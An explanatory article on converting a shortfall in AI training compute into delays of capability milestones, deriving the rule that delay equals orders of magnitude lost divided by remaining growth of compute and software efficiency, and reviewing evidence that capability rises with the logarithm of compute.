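# Converting a Shortfall in Training Compute into Delay of AI Capability Milestones

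## Training compute, software progress and capability milestones

Training a large AI model takes a large amount of arithmetic, which researchers call *compute*. The arithmetic is run over text, images and worked problems, and it adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly at each step. Since about 2020 the biggest training runs have grown severalfold every year, and models have improved as the runs grew. Many forecasts of when AI will reach a particular ability assume that this growth will continue. If it slows because chips, power or money run short, the ability should arrive later than forecast. How much later can be partly calculated.

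### Compute, software and their product

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, so the total for a training run is chip speed times the number of chips times the running time. A hundred thousand chips, each running at a full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days, would perform about 9×10^26 FLOP. Real runs fall well short of their chips' rated speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train, and in mid-2026 still listed it as the largest known run.

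Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP adds one OOM, and going from 10^27 to 10^28 adds another. A doubling adds about 0.30 OOMs, because 10^0.30 is about 2.

A developer uses only part of its compute to train the model it releases. Suppose a company has 10×10^26 FLOP to use in a year. It uses 2×10^26 to train its new flagship model (its *training compute*, C), 5×10^26 for trial runs that compare data mixtures or test new designs (its *experiment compute*, E), and 3×10^26 to answer customers' questions. Its *R&D compute* is training plus experiment compute, here 7×10^26. These figures are invented, but the small share for the final run is realistic. A March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs make up a minority of R&D compute spending. A company that loses a third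 of its chips can therefore shrink the flagship, or protect it and cut experiments, which would later slow its search for better methods.

Better training methods reach the same capability with less compute. If a developer cleans up its training data and then reaches a test score with 2×10^25 FLOP that used to take 10^26, its *software efficiency* (A) has risen fivefold. *Software progress* is the yearly growth of A. According to an Epoch AI newsletter post, OpenAI's 2025 open model gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam than GPT-3 did, although both models took the same amount of training compute.

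*Effective compute* is the product of the two factors, A × C. It is the training compute that a developer would have needed to get the same model with the old methods. If A doubles over a year while C grows fivefold, effective compute grows tenfold. In OOMs the factors add, 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00, which is the main reason for using OOMs. Epoch AI plots capability against training compute as a line, and each new method shifts the whole line sideways. It calls this picture oversimplified because some methods may save more compute in large runs than in small ones. The size of the yearly shift is poorly known, and the error bars on the estimates that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

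### Ways of stating a milestone

A delay needs something to delay, and forecasters have tended to choose among a few kinds of target.

One is the *time horizon*, from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of a set of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Each AI agent tries each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

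A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an engineer who has worked on the code for years.

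One milestone on this scale is a one-month time horizon, or about 170 working hours. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so this milestone is between three and four doublings beyond that limit. Until someone builds longer tasks, any forecast of its date is an extrapolation, and so is any estimate of how long a compute shortfall would delay it.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, takes a broader sample. As Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it, the index combined 41 benchmarks (fixed tests with a score) into one scale of general capability as of mid-2026. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which in slightly different letters is

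expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(K − D)))

Here K is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with K near D. A model whose K equals D should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The effect of a one-point ECI increase on a model's score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. An increase from ECI 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value on its own "is an abstract number".

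The highest score on the index has risen in nearly a straight line, which makes the index convenient for dating milestones. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), against 6 points a year for models without that ability. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so on trend a score of 180 would arrive around September 2027. A delay of a month or two would be hard to detect, because the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model, runs from 158.7 to 164.4, and that range of nearly six points equals about five months of progress at the current pace. Epoch AI computes the index from benchmark scores alone, without information about compute or release dates, so using it to test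 whether capability follows compute is not circular.

The last kind of milestone is a system that can do a particular job, such as an "automated coder", which is roughly an AI that could take over all of the coding work at a leading AI company. People care more about this milestone than about a score of 180 on an index, but it is much harder to date. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. That figure alone probably doesn't make Claude an automated coder, because the company's headcount grew by about 170% over the same year and people still have to decide what to write and check the results. Epoch AI's *Publications* records in November 2026 that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily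 work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. Because no benchmark directly measures whether a system is an automated coder, a forecaster generally has to tie the milestone to something measurable, such as a time horizon of a certain length, and the uncertainty about that link adds to the forecast's other uncertainties.

### Current growth rates, in one unit

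Sources quote growth sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time. Both convert to OOMs a year:

OOMs a year = log10(yearly factor) = 3.61 / (doubling time in months)

The 3.61 is 12 months times 0.301, the number of OOMs in a doubling. A quantity that doubles every 9 months grows by 3.61 / 9 = 0.40 OOM a year, which is a factor of 10^0.40, or about 2.5.

The headline rate is the growth of frontier training compute, the compute used to train the largest models of the day. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated 5 November 2026) gives 5× a year since 2020, or 0.70 OOM a year. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI published a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOM. The dashboard also shows the trend among the top five models growing about 10,000-fold since 2020. That is four OOMs, which would take 5.7 years at 0.70 a year, so the two figures agree.

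The rate is listed below with related rates. All the yearly factors come from Epoch AI, and the doubling times for the two companies are calculated with the formula.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
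| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

The two company rows date from 18 November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. As a cross-check, the same expense rose 329% (a factor of 4.3) over the first nine months of the year, according to Anthropic's filing.

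These rows are in dollars, and a dollar buys more compute each year. Adding the 0.17 OOM from better chips raises OpenAI's 0.48 to 0.65 and Anthropic's 0.60 to 0.78 (0.775 before rounding). As yearly factors, those are about 4.5× and 6×, one on each side of the 5× trend. This agreement is not strong evidence, because both companies' bills include compute used to serve customers rather than train models, and chip rents may not fall as fast as the cost of the hardware.

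Frontier training compute has been growing by 0.70 OOM a year, while the computing power of new chips grows by 0.40. Developers can cover the difference for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips for one run or by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4× (0.15 OOM) a year, and expects it to reach a practical ceiling of around nine months in about 2027, give or take two years. If training time stopped growing and the other trends continued, training compute would grow by 0.55 OOM (3.6×) a year instead of 0.70 (5×). After two years, the largest run would be about half as large as under the old trend.

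The usual rule estimates delay by dividing the missing orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute by the OOMs of growth that remain each year. Percentage cuts reported in the news therefore have to be converted to OOMs first. A 50% cut is 0.30 OOM, and a 90% cut is 1 OOM.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, both the financing and the construction of data centres began to look less certain. At least 47 large projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked during the year, according to a Financial Times count cited in Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026). Credit also tightened. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported on 25 November that the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had climbed to almost 18%. On the same day, according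 to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), the Nasdaq-100 share index briefly stood 20% below its October record close, and an index of chip makers had lost more than 43% since June. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published in August before the worst of the selling, argued from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Share prices also do not measure training compute, and Epoch AI's November figure for its growth was still 5× a year. But that figure is an average going back to 2020, so it would be slow to show a recent slowdown. Because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, many of the projects that stall in 2026 would be missing from the compute available in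 2028.

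## The delay formula: orders of magnitude lost divided by the growth that remains

Suppose a developer planned a large training run for 2028 but gets only a tenth of the compute it expected. It will probably still reach the capability it was aiming for, but later, because its chip supply keeps growing and its methods keep improving. The delay is the time this growth takes to make up the missing factor of ten.

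### Deriving the rule

If effective compute is plotted in OOMs against the date, steady growth is a straight line. The *baseline* is the path the developer would have followed without the shortfall, and a lower line shows the path it actually follows. The milestone needs a fixed amount of effective compute, so it is a horizontal line.

The baseline crosses the horizontal line on a certain date. On that date the actual path is still some distance below, and that distance, in OOMs, is the *shortfall*, L. From then on the actual path climbs by r OOMs a year, the *remaining growth rate*. After d years it has climbed r × d, and it reaches the milestone when r × d equals L. So

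delay = L / r

The growth rate r includes growth in both compute and software efficiency. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates in OOMs add. If compute grows 5× a year and software efficiency grows 3×, r is 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs a year, or 15×. A shortfall of one OOM then takes 1 / 1.18 = 0.85 years to make up, or about 10 months. If growth is uneven, r is the average over the wait.

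*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger spending and better algorithms into a single growth rate for effective compute of about 10× a year, which it calls conservative. At 10× a year, r is 1, so each OOM lost causes one year of delay, close to the 10 months above.

L is the compute gap on the day the baseline would have reached the milestone, which may be years after the disruption starts. If a developer's compute growth slows today, its shortfall starts at zero and builds up over the following years, so it may be large for a distant milestone.

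### What the rule requires of capability

The derivation's only assumptions about capability are that it rises whenever effective compute rises and that nothing else affects it. Each level of capability then corresponds to one level of effective compute, so a developer reaches both on the same date. The delay is therefore L / r whether the curve that connects them is straight, flattens out or has a steep stretch in the middle.

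The shape of the curve does affect how many OOMs away a milestone is. For example, a score of 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 14 points above the September 2026 leader, or one year away at the current pace. If effective compute has been growing 1.18 OOMs a year, each OOM has added about 12 points, and if that rate holds, the milestone is 1.18 OOMs away. If returns are instead about to halve, so that each OOM adds only 6 points, the milestone is 2.35 OOMs away and the baseline itself takes two years to reach it instead of one.

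A one-off tenfold loss of compute delays the score of 180 by 10 months in both cases. But if compute stopped growing, the delay would be about a year and a half on the straight line and nearly three years on the bent one, where the shortfall has twice as long to build up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a similar effect in a model of METR's time horizon, though in their model software progress also slows when compute does. When they let the returns to compute diminish, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from 2 years to 7.

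The condition that nothing else affects capability is harder to meet. It implies that a tenfold gain from better methods has the same effect as a tenfold gain from more chips. If some methods work better in larger runs, a developer that loses training compute also loses some software efficiency, and L is larger than the compute loss alone. The rule also uses only the size of the latest run, whereas a model in which training compute accumulates over time gives a different delay after a sudden cut.

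### Three shapes of shortfall

In the examples below, compute initially grows 5× a year, and software grows 3× a year throughout. Together they initially add 1.176 OOMs of effective compute a year, so the baseline reaches the milestone, which is 3 OOMs away, in 3 / 1.176 ≈ 2.6 years.

The simplest shortfall is a one-off loss. A developer loses 90% of its compute, perhaps because a supplier fails, and then grows at the old rate from the lower level. On the chart, the lines with and without the loss are parallel, one OOM apart. Every later milestone arrives about 10 months late, whether it was due next year or in 2035.

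In a slowdown, no existing compute is lost, but compute grows 2× a year from now on instead of 5×. The remaining growth rate is 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 OOMs a year, so the milestone takes 3 / 0.78 = 3.85 years instead of 2.55, a delay of 1.3 years. The formula gives the same answer. After 2.55 years, compute is 0.40 × 2.55 = 1.02 OOMs behind, and making that up at 0.78 OOMs a year takes 1.02 / 0.78 = 1.3 years.

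In a compute freeze, only software improves, so the milestone takes 3 / 0.48 = 6.3 years, a delay of 3.7 years. A spending freeze is less severe, because a developer that spends the same amount every year still gains 0.17 OOM a year from better performance per dollar. It would reach the milestone in 4.6 years, a delay of 2.1 years.

The delays in a slowdown or a freeze grow with the distance to the milestone. If D is that distance in OOMs and g is the baseline growth rate, then the wait changes from D / g to D / r, so

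delay = D × (1/r − 1/g)

| Distance of milestone | Baseline arrival | Delay from one-off 10× loss | Delay if compute grows 2× a year | Delay if compute freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 OOMs | 2.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 5 OOMs | 4.3 years | 0.9 years | 2.2 years | 6.2 years |

The one-off loss causes a longer delay than the slowdown for milestones less than about 2 OOMs away, and the slowdown causes a longer delay for more distant ones.

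A forecaster who has a baseline date can also calculate the delay without knowing the distance in OOMs. A change in growth rate multiplies the whole wait by g / r, which is 1.5 for the slowdown and 2.5 for the freeze. If the forecaster expected a milestone in four years on the old trend, it would take six years under the slowdown and ten under the freeze.

The result for a one-off loss also appears in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models a lab that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research while its total compute doubles every six months. Suppose the lab does no capability research for a year. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so it can give capability research an eighth of its compute instead of the usual half and still start with the same research compute that an on-time lab started with. It then follows the on-time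 lab's path and reaches every milestone twelve months late. By the same reasoning, a developer that has always had a quarter of a rival's research compute, with the same growth rate, trails the rival by a year.

With software progress of 3× a year, L / r gives a shorter delay for a fourfold loss, 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.48) years, or under 7 months. The two answers differ because Gan's lab makes all of its progress with its own research compute. If it starts a year late, its discoveries also come a year late, and only compute growth helps close the gap. The shorter delay applies to a developer whose methods improve on schedule regardless of its chip supply. Real developers are presumably somewhere in between, since they learn from others' published work but also depend on their own experiments.

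### When compute returns to trend

People use "back to trend" to mean either that compute returns to its old growth rate from a lower level, or that it returns to the level it would have reached without the shortfall.

Suppose compute freezes for two years and then resumes growing at 5× a year. At the end of the freeze, the developer is 1.40 OOMs behind the baseline and stays that far behind. Every milestone the baseline would have reached after the freeze comes 1.40 / 1.18 = 1.2 years late. The delay is about 14 months rather than 24 because software kept improving during the freeze.

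Suppose instead that compute makes up the whole shortfall during the third year. It would have to grow 125-fold that year, because the baseline grows 5× in each of the three years. A milestone 2 OOMs away, due on the baseline after 20 months, would arrive about 8 months late. One 3 OOMs away would arrive 3 months late, and one 4 OOMs away would arrive on time. More distant milestones are delayed less in this case, whereas in a lasting slowdown they are delayed more.

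Such a jump is conceivable if chips have been piling up unused. If a government banned large training runs for some years while chip factories kept working, developers could start much larger runs as soon as the ban ended. People who discuss pauses in AI development call this *hardware overhang*. AI Impacts' historical survey *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found almost no cases of other technologies catching up with their old trend in this way after an interruption. This is only moderate evidence about AI, because chips, its main input, can be stockpiled.

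A shortfall caused by a lack of money, power or factories is different, because the missing chips don't exist. The total computing power of new chips grows about 2.5× a year, so the whole industry could not increase its training compute 125-fold in a year without taking most of it from other uses. A single developer could do so more easily, by buying or renting its competitors' compute. For an industry-wide shortfall, one should probably assume at most a return to the old growth rate, and even that may be optimistic.

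### Dividing by the old growth rate

A common mistake is to divide the shortfall by compute's previous growth rate. This gives the correct delay for a one-off loss followed by full recovery of growth, because the previous and remaining rates are equal. In the other cases, it underestimates the delay.

In the freeze example, which starts in January 2027, the baseline reaches the 3-OOM milestone in mid-2029, when the shortfall is 1.78 OOMs. The developer is growing at 0.48 OOMs a year, so it needs another 3.7 years and arrives in the spring of 2033. Dividing by the old rate of 1.18 OOMs a year would give a delay of only 1.5 years and an arrival around the start of 2031.

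In mid-2029 the frozen developer has the capability that the baseline reached in early 2028, which puts it 1.5 years behind the trend. The delay is how much longer the developer will take to reach the baseline's mid-2029 capability. The two figures are equal only when both paths are rising at the same speed.

News reports tend to encourage this mistake by stating losses in months of progress. If an analyst says that a cancelled data centre "sets a company back six months", the analyst probably calculated that figure from the old growth trend. It is a fair estimate of the delay if the company's growth then returns to normal. If the cancellation is part of a wider slowdown, the company needs more than six months to make up the loss, and it falls further behind the old trend in the meantime.

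A related mistake is to leave software progress out of the denominator. Dividing a tenfold loss by compute growth alone gives 1 / 0.70 years, or 17 months, instead of 10. Those 17 months are the delay in training compute, which equals the delay in capability only if software progress depends entirely on compute, as in Gan's model.

### How much the software rate matters

The examples so far use a well-known published estimate of 3× a year for software, but a newsletter post from Epoch AI argues that this is too low. The post gives a best guess of 10× a year once all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The next table applies that range to a shortfall of exactly one OOM on the date when the baseline would have reached the milestone. In one column compute keeps growing 5× a year after that date, and in the other it stops growing.

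| Software progress a year | Growth rate with compute at 5× | Delay, compute still growing | Delay, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.00 OOM a year | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 1.18 OOMs a year | 10 months | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1.70 OOMs a year | 7 months | 1.0 year |
| 50× | 2.40 OOMs a year | 5 months | 0.6 years |

While compute is growing, the delay ranges from 5 months to a year across all the estimates of software progress, a factor of 2.4. That range is modest given how poorly anyone knows the rate of software progress, so the delay from a one-off loss is fairly predictable. With compute frozen, the delay varies by a factor of almost six, because software progress is then the only growth in the denominator.

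A given loss of compute causes less delay if software progress is faster. The past rate of capability improvement is known, and it came from compute and software together, so the more software contributed, the less compute did. If compute grows 5× a year, it accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute when software improves 3× a year, and 41% when software improves 10× a year.

The numbers in the bottom right of the table are the least reliable because they take a software rate measured while compute was growing fast and apply it to a developer with no new compute. If software progress also slows when compute does, the frozen column understates the delay, especially in the rows where software contributes most to growth.

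### The baseline and Epoch AI's lead-time argument

L is the gap between actual training compute and what it would have been without the shortfall. The second quantity can't be observed, so it is usually estimated by extending the past trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, notes that if training compute kept growing 5× a year until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. But a forecaster may have had good reasons to expect slower growth even before the shortfall, in which case extending the trend overstates L.

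The best-developed reason is construction time. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, written for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho (2025) argued that larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. They define *lead time* as the time from planning a new model to releasing it. Developers could once rent enough compute within days, but today's scale requires new buildings and power plants, and larger scales will require new chip factories. Epoch AI's estimates are as follows.

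| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

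Together, these add about one year of lead time for each tenfold increase in compute. The lead time slows growth because few investors would pay for a thousandfold increase at once, when the cost would be enormous and the returns are uncertain. They are more likely to pay for a smaller step, then wait to see the resulting model's revenue before deciding on the next. Each wait gets longer as the steps get bigger.

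The post applied this to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2× a year. On that trend a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times. A trillion dollars is 1.8 OOMs above $15 billion, so a single delay of one year per OOM would total less than two years. The delay reaches five years because the waits at successive steps add up.

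The argument concerns a company's total stock of compute. It allows for training runs to keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if companies give training a larger share of the total. This matters for choosing a baseline in late 2026, because normal growth of the largest runs would not yet be evidence against the argument.

Other evidence since then has gone somewhat against it. The 2025 post projected that Hyperion, a data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts that Meta is building, would arrive in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected it to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. Epoch AI's November figure for the growth of OpenAI's compute spending was also higher than the post's, at 3× a year compared with 2.2×, although the two figures may cover different periods.

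Epoch AI's figure of about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre is also near the low end of the table. It runs from the first clearing of land to the point at which a site reaches one gigawatt, and Epoch AI dates both using satellite images, permits and company statements. This is not quite a lead time in the post's sense, because it leaves out the planning and fundraising beforehand and the training and release of a model afterwards. The figure also covers only some American sites, and some of the dates are projections. Even so, it gives little sign that construction at this scale has become much slower than the post assumes.

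The post acknowledges that its numbers are rough. Its central estimate here is that lead times grow by 8 months for each tenfold increase, which is lower than the year it uses elsewhere, and it treats 4 months as plausible. It also notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and that a government in a hurry could shorten the process. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the effect, which seems reasonable. A forecaster who accepts that direction should use a baseline that bends below the trend in the late 2020s, but it is hard to say how far.

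The choice of baseline changes how much delay a forecaster attributes to an event. Suppose tight credit limits the largest training run of 2030 to 300 times today's compute, and that afterwards compute grows 2× a year and software 3×, or 0.78 OOM a year combined. Against the 3,000× trend, the shortfall is one OOM and the delay is 1 / 0.78 = 1.3 years, or about 15 months. A forecaster who already expected long lead times might have used a 1,000× baseline with the same later growth, which gives a shortfall of 0.52 OOM and a delay of 8 months. Both forecasters expect the milestone at the same time, but the second thinks 7 of the 15 months would have happened without the tight credit.

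Before adding a delay to a published date, one has to know what growth the forecaster assumed. Adding 15 months to a forecast that already includes slow construction counts part of the delay twice. Whitfill and colleagues avoid this by stating both paths. Their baseline is the growth of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, and their slower path comes from OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. Their delays therefore measure how far the company's plan falls behind the old trend, not the effect of getting less compute than planned.

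### A delay of compute is longer than the delay of capability

In Epoch AI's example, the trillion-dollar cluster comes five years late, but the capability expected from it would be delayed by less, because the methods of 2031 or 2032 would get more out of a smaller cluster.

By this formula, a trillion-dollar cluster that arrives five years late delays capability by about 13 months, if the share of compute that goes to training stays the same and software progress continues at 3× a year. On the old trend, OpenAI's compute stock, measured in dollars, grows 0.34 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and reaches $1 trillion after 5.3 years. If it takes 10.3 years instead, average growth is 0.18 OOM a year, and the stock is about 0.88 OOM short around the end of 2030. Growth then makes up 0.83 OOM a year, of which 0.18 comes from spending, 0.17 from cheaper chips and 0.48 from software. Dividing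 0.88 by 0.83 gives a delay of just under 1.1 years.

The ratio between the two delays is not an accident of these numbers. The 0.88 OOM that is missing at the end of 2030 is, by definition, what spending will supply over the next five years at 0.18 a year. Spending is only about a fifth of the remaining growth in effective compute, so the full growth covers the same distance in about a fifth of the time. In general

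delay of capability = delay of compute × (growth of compute / growth of effective compute)

with both growth rates taken over the wait. Here "compute" means the compute that a fixed budget of dollars represents, and cheaper chips count with software as growth that goes on regardless. The actual path would also slow gradually instead of following a straight line, which would leave the stock less far behind in 2030 and make the delay a little shorter.

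The difference between the compute delay and the capability delay grows as compute growth slows. If compute is growing 5× a year, a one-off tenfold loss delays compute by 17 months and capability by 10. If compute is barely growing, the loss delays compute milestones by many years but capability milestones by far less, provided software progress continues.

Predictions that AI progress will take decades sometimes consider only training compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online post, estimates that training compute will grow at a third to a quarter of its current pace after 2027–2029, so that repeating the roughly 6 years of scaling since the release of ChatGPT would take 20–25 years. The 20–25 years applies only to training compute. If training compute growth fell from 0.70 to 0.20 OOM a year and software progress stayed at 3× a year, gaining as much effective compute as in 6 years on trend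 would take about 10 years.

According to the post, the supply of natural text for training will run out at around the same time, which is a further reason for pessimism. In the formula, this would mean slower software progress, since better data is a large part of what software efficiency measures. If software progress fell to 2× a year, the 10 years would become 14.

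## Whether capability rises with the logarithm of compute

The delay from a slowdown or a freeze depends on how many orders of magnitude of effective compute away the milestone is. To estimate that distance, forecasters must assume how steeply capability rises with effective compute. They usually assume that it rises with the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase brings the same gain, whether from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP or from 10^26 to 10^27.

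### Two versions of the assumption

For a test score or an index such as the ECI, the assumption is a straight line:

K = a + k × log10(A × C)

In the equation K = a + k log₁₀(A × C), K is capability, A × C is effective compute, a is a constant and k is the gain per OOM. If k is 9 points, a developer needs ten times the effective compute to gain 9 points and a hundred times to gain 18. Each extra point requires more FLOP than the one before, but the same fraction of an OOM.

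Time horizons grow by multiplication, so for them the assumption takes logarithms on both sides:

log10 H = b + γ × log10(A × C)

H is the horizon, b is a constant and γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. If γ is 0.45, then 1% more compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, and ten times more compute lengthens it 2.8-fold. Doubling the horizon takes about 4.7 times as much compute.

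The two versions are equivalent if each extra index point multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, using models that METR had also measured. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models, and on the rest the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. On the paper's scale, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units. Most individual benchmarks accounted for less of the variation, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data.

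### Early evidence

The idea comes from *scaling laws*, which relate a model's size, training data and compute to its errors. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly, following a power law, as training compute grows. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how best to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Their formula is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained. Both results concern prediction error, which is not a measure of useful ability.

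CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied such predictions to computer programming. It estimated that a model with a $10 million computing budget writes programs that pass their tests about 65% of the time. The pass rate rises to about 75% at $100 million, 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion. CSET describes these returns as sharply diminishing. The gain per tenfold increase in budget falls from 10 percentage points to 5, and then to an average of about 3.

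Some of that shrinkage comes from using percentages, which cannot exceed 100. The odds of passing (successes per failure) rise from 1.9 to 3 to 4 to 9, a factor of 1.6 for the first tenfold increase and about 1.3 for each one after it, so beyond $100 million the proportional gain in odds per OOM is nearly constant. In the ECI formula, each extra index point likewise multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. CSET notes that actual pass rates had already overtaken its predictions because people had found better ways to use existing models.

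Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that in fields with a longer history, including chess, Go and weather forecasting, performance improved by steady amounts while computing power grew exponentially. This suggests that the logarithmic pattern is not peculiar to language models. But chess programs and weather models do much of their computing at run time, so these cases are better evidence about run-time compute than about training compute.

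For language models, Epoch AI plotted scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, against estimated training compute. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models do little better than guessing. Above it, scores rise about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a gain of around 17 points on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, but the trend there is much noisier.

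These slopes mix the effect of compute with the effect of software, because larger models also tend to be newer. The scatter around them is also large. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 43% on GPQA Diamond with an estimated 1.3×10^24 FLOP of training compute, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with 16 times as much. Isolating the effect of compute requires comparing models that differ in little else.

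### Tests within one family of models

Some developers release the same model in several sizes, trained with nearly the same data and methods. Within such a family, software efficiency is roughly constant and only compute varies. Whitfill and colleagues used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which together cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

They estimated most of the time horizons indirectly, using a METR method that converts a model's benchmark scores into a time horizon. They ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR normally does, and they advise giving those measurements less weight. They also dropped the smallest Qwen model's GPQA result because even the next size up scored close to chance.

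That left 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all of them, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (an R² of 0.906). An R² of 1 would require every combination to follow a straight line with the same slope.

The fit is worst for the largest models, whose horizons are shorter than the line predicts. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the model with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had too little text for its size and used its compute inefficiently. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the prediction error each model should have, and then the least compute that could have produced that error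 with the best split between model size and amount of text. The correction raised the R² to 0.949 and gave the elasticity of about 0.45 used in the example above.

A high R² is weak evidence for a straight line here, because almost any smooth rise over four orders of magnitude would produce a high R². Whitfill and colleagues' robustness check is more informative. When they allowed the line to bend, the R² rose to 0.972, which explains nearly half of the variation that the straight line had missed, and the best fit had an elasticity that falls as compute grows. The 30 points also come from only two families. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, and note that other theories also predict a constant elasticity.

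The test also stops well short of frontier training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP and Grok 4 about 13 times as much. Applying the elasticity to runs in 2028 or 2030 means extending the line by several orders of magnitude in the direction where it already seems to be bending.

Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison using the ECI instead of the horizon, in what appears to be the latest published fit of the ECI to compute. They did not build any link to compute into the index, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute was not guaranteed. They used four models from each of three Llama generations and expected a straight line within each generation. The slopes were 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Multiplying by 2.3 converts them to gains per OOM.

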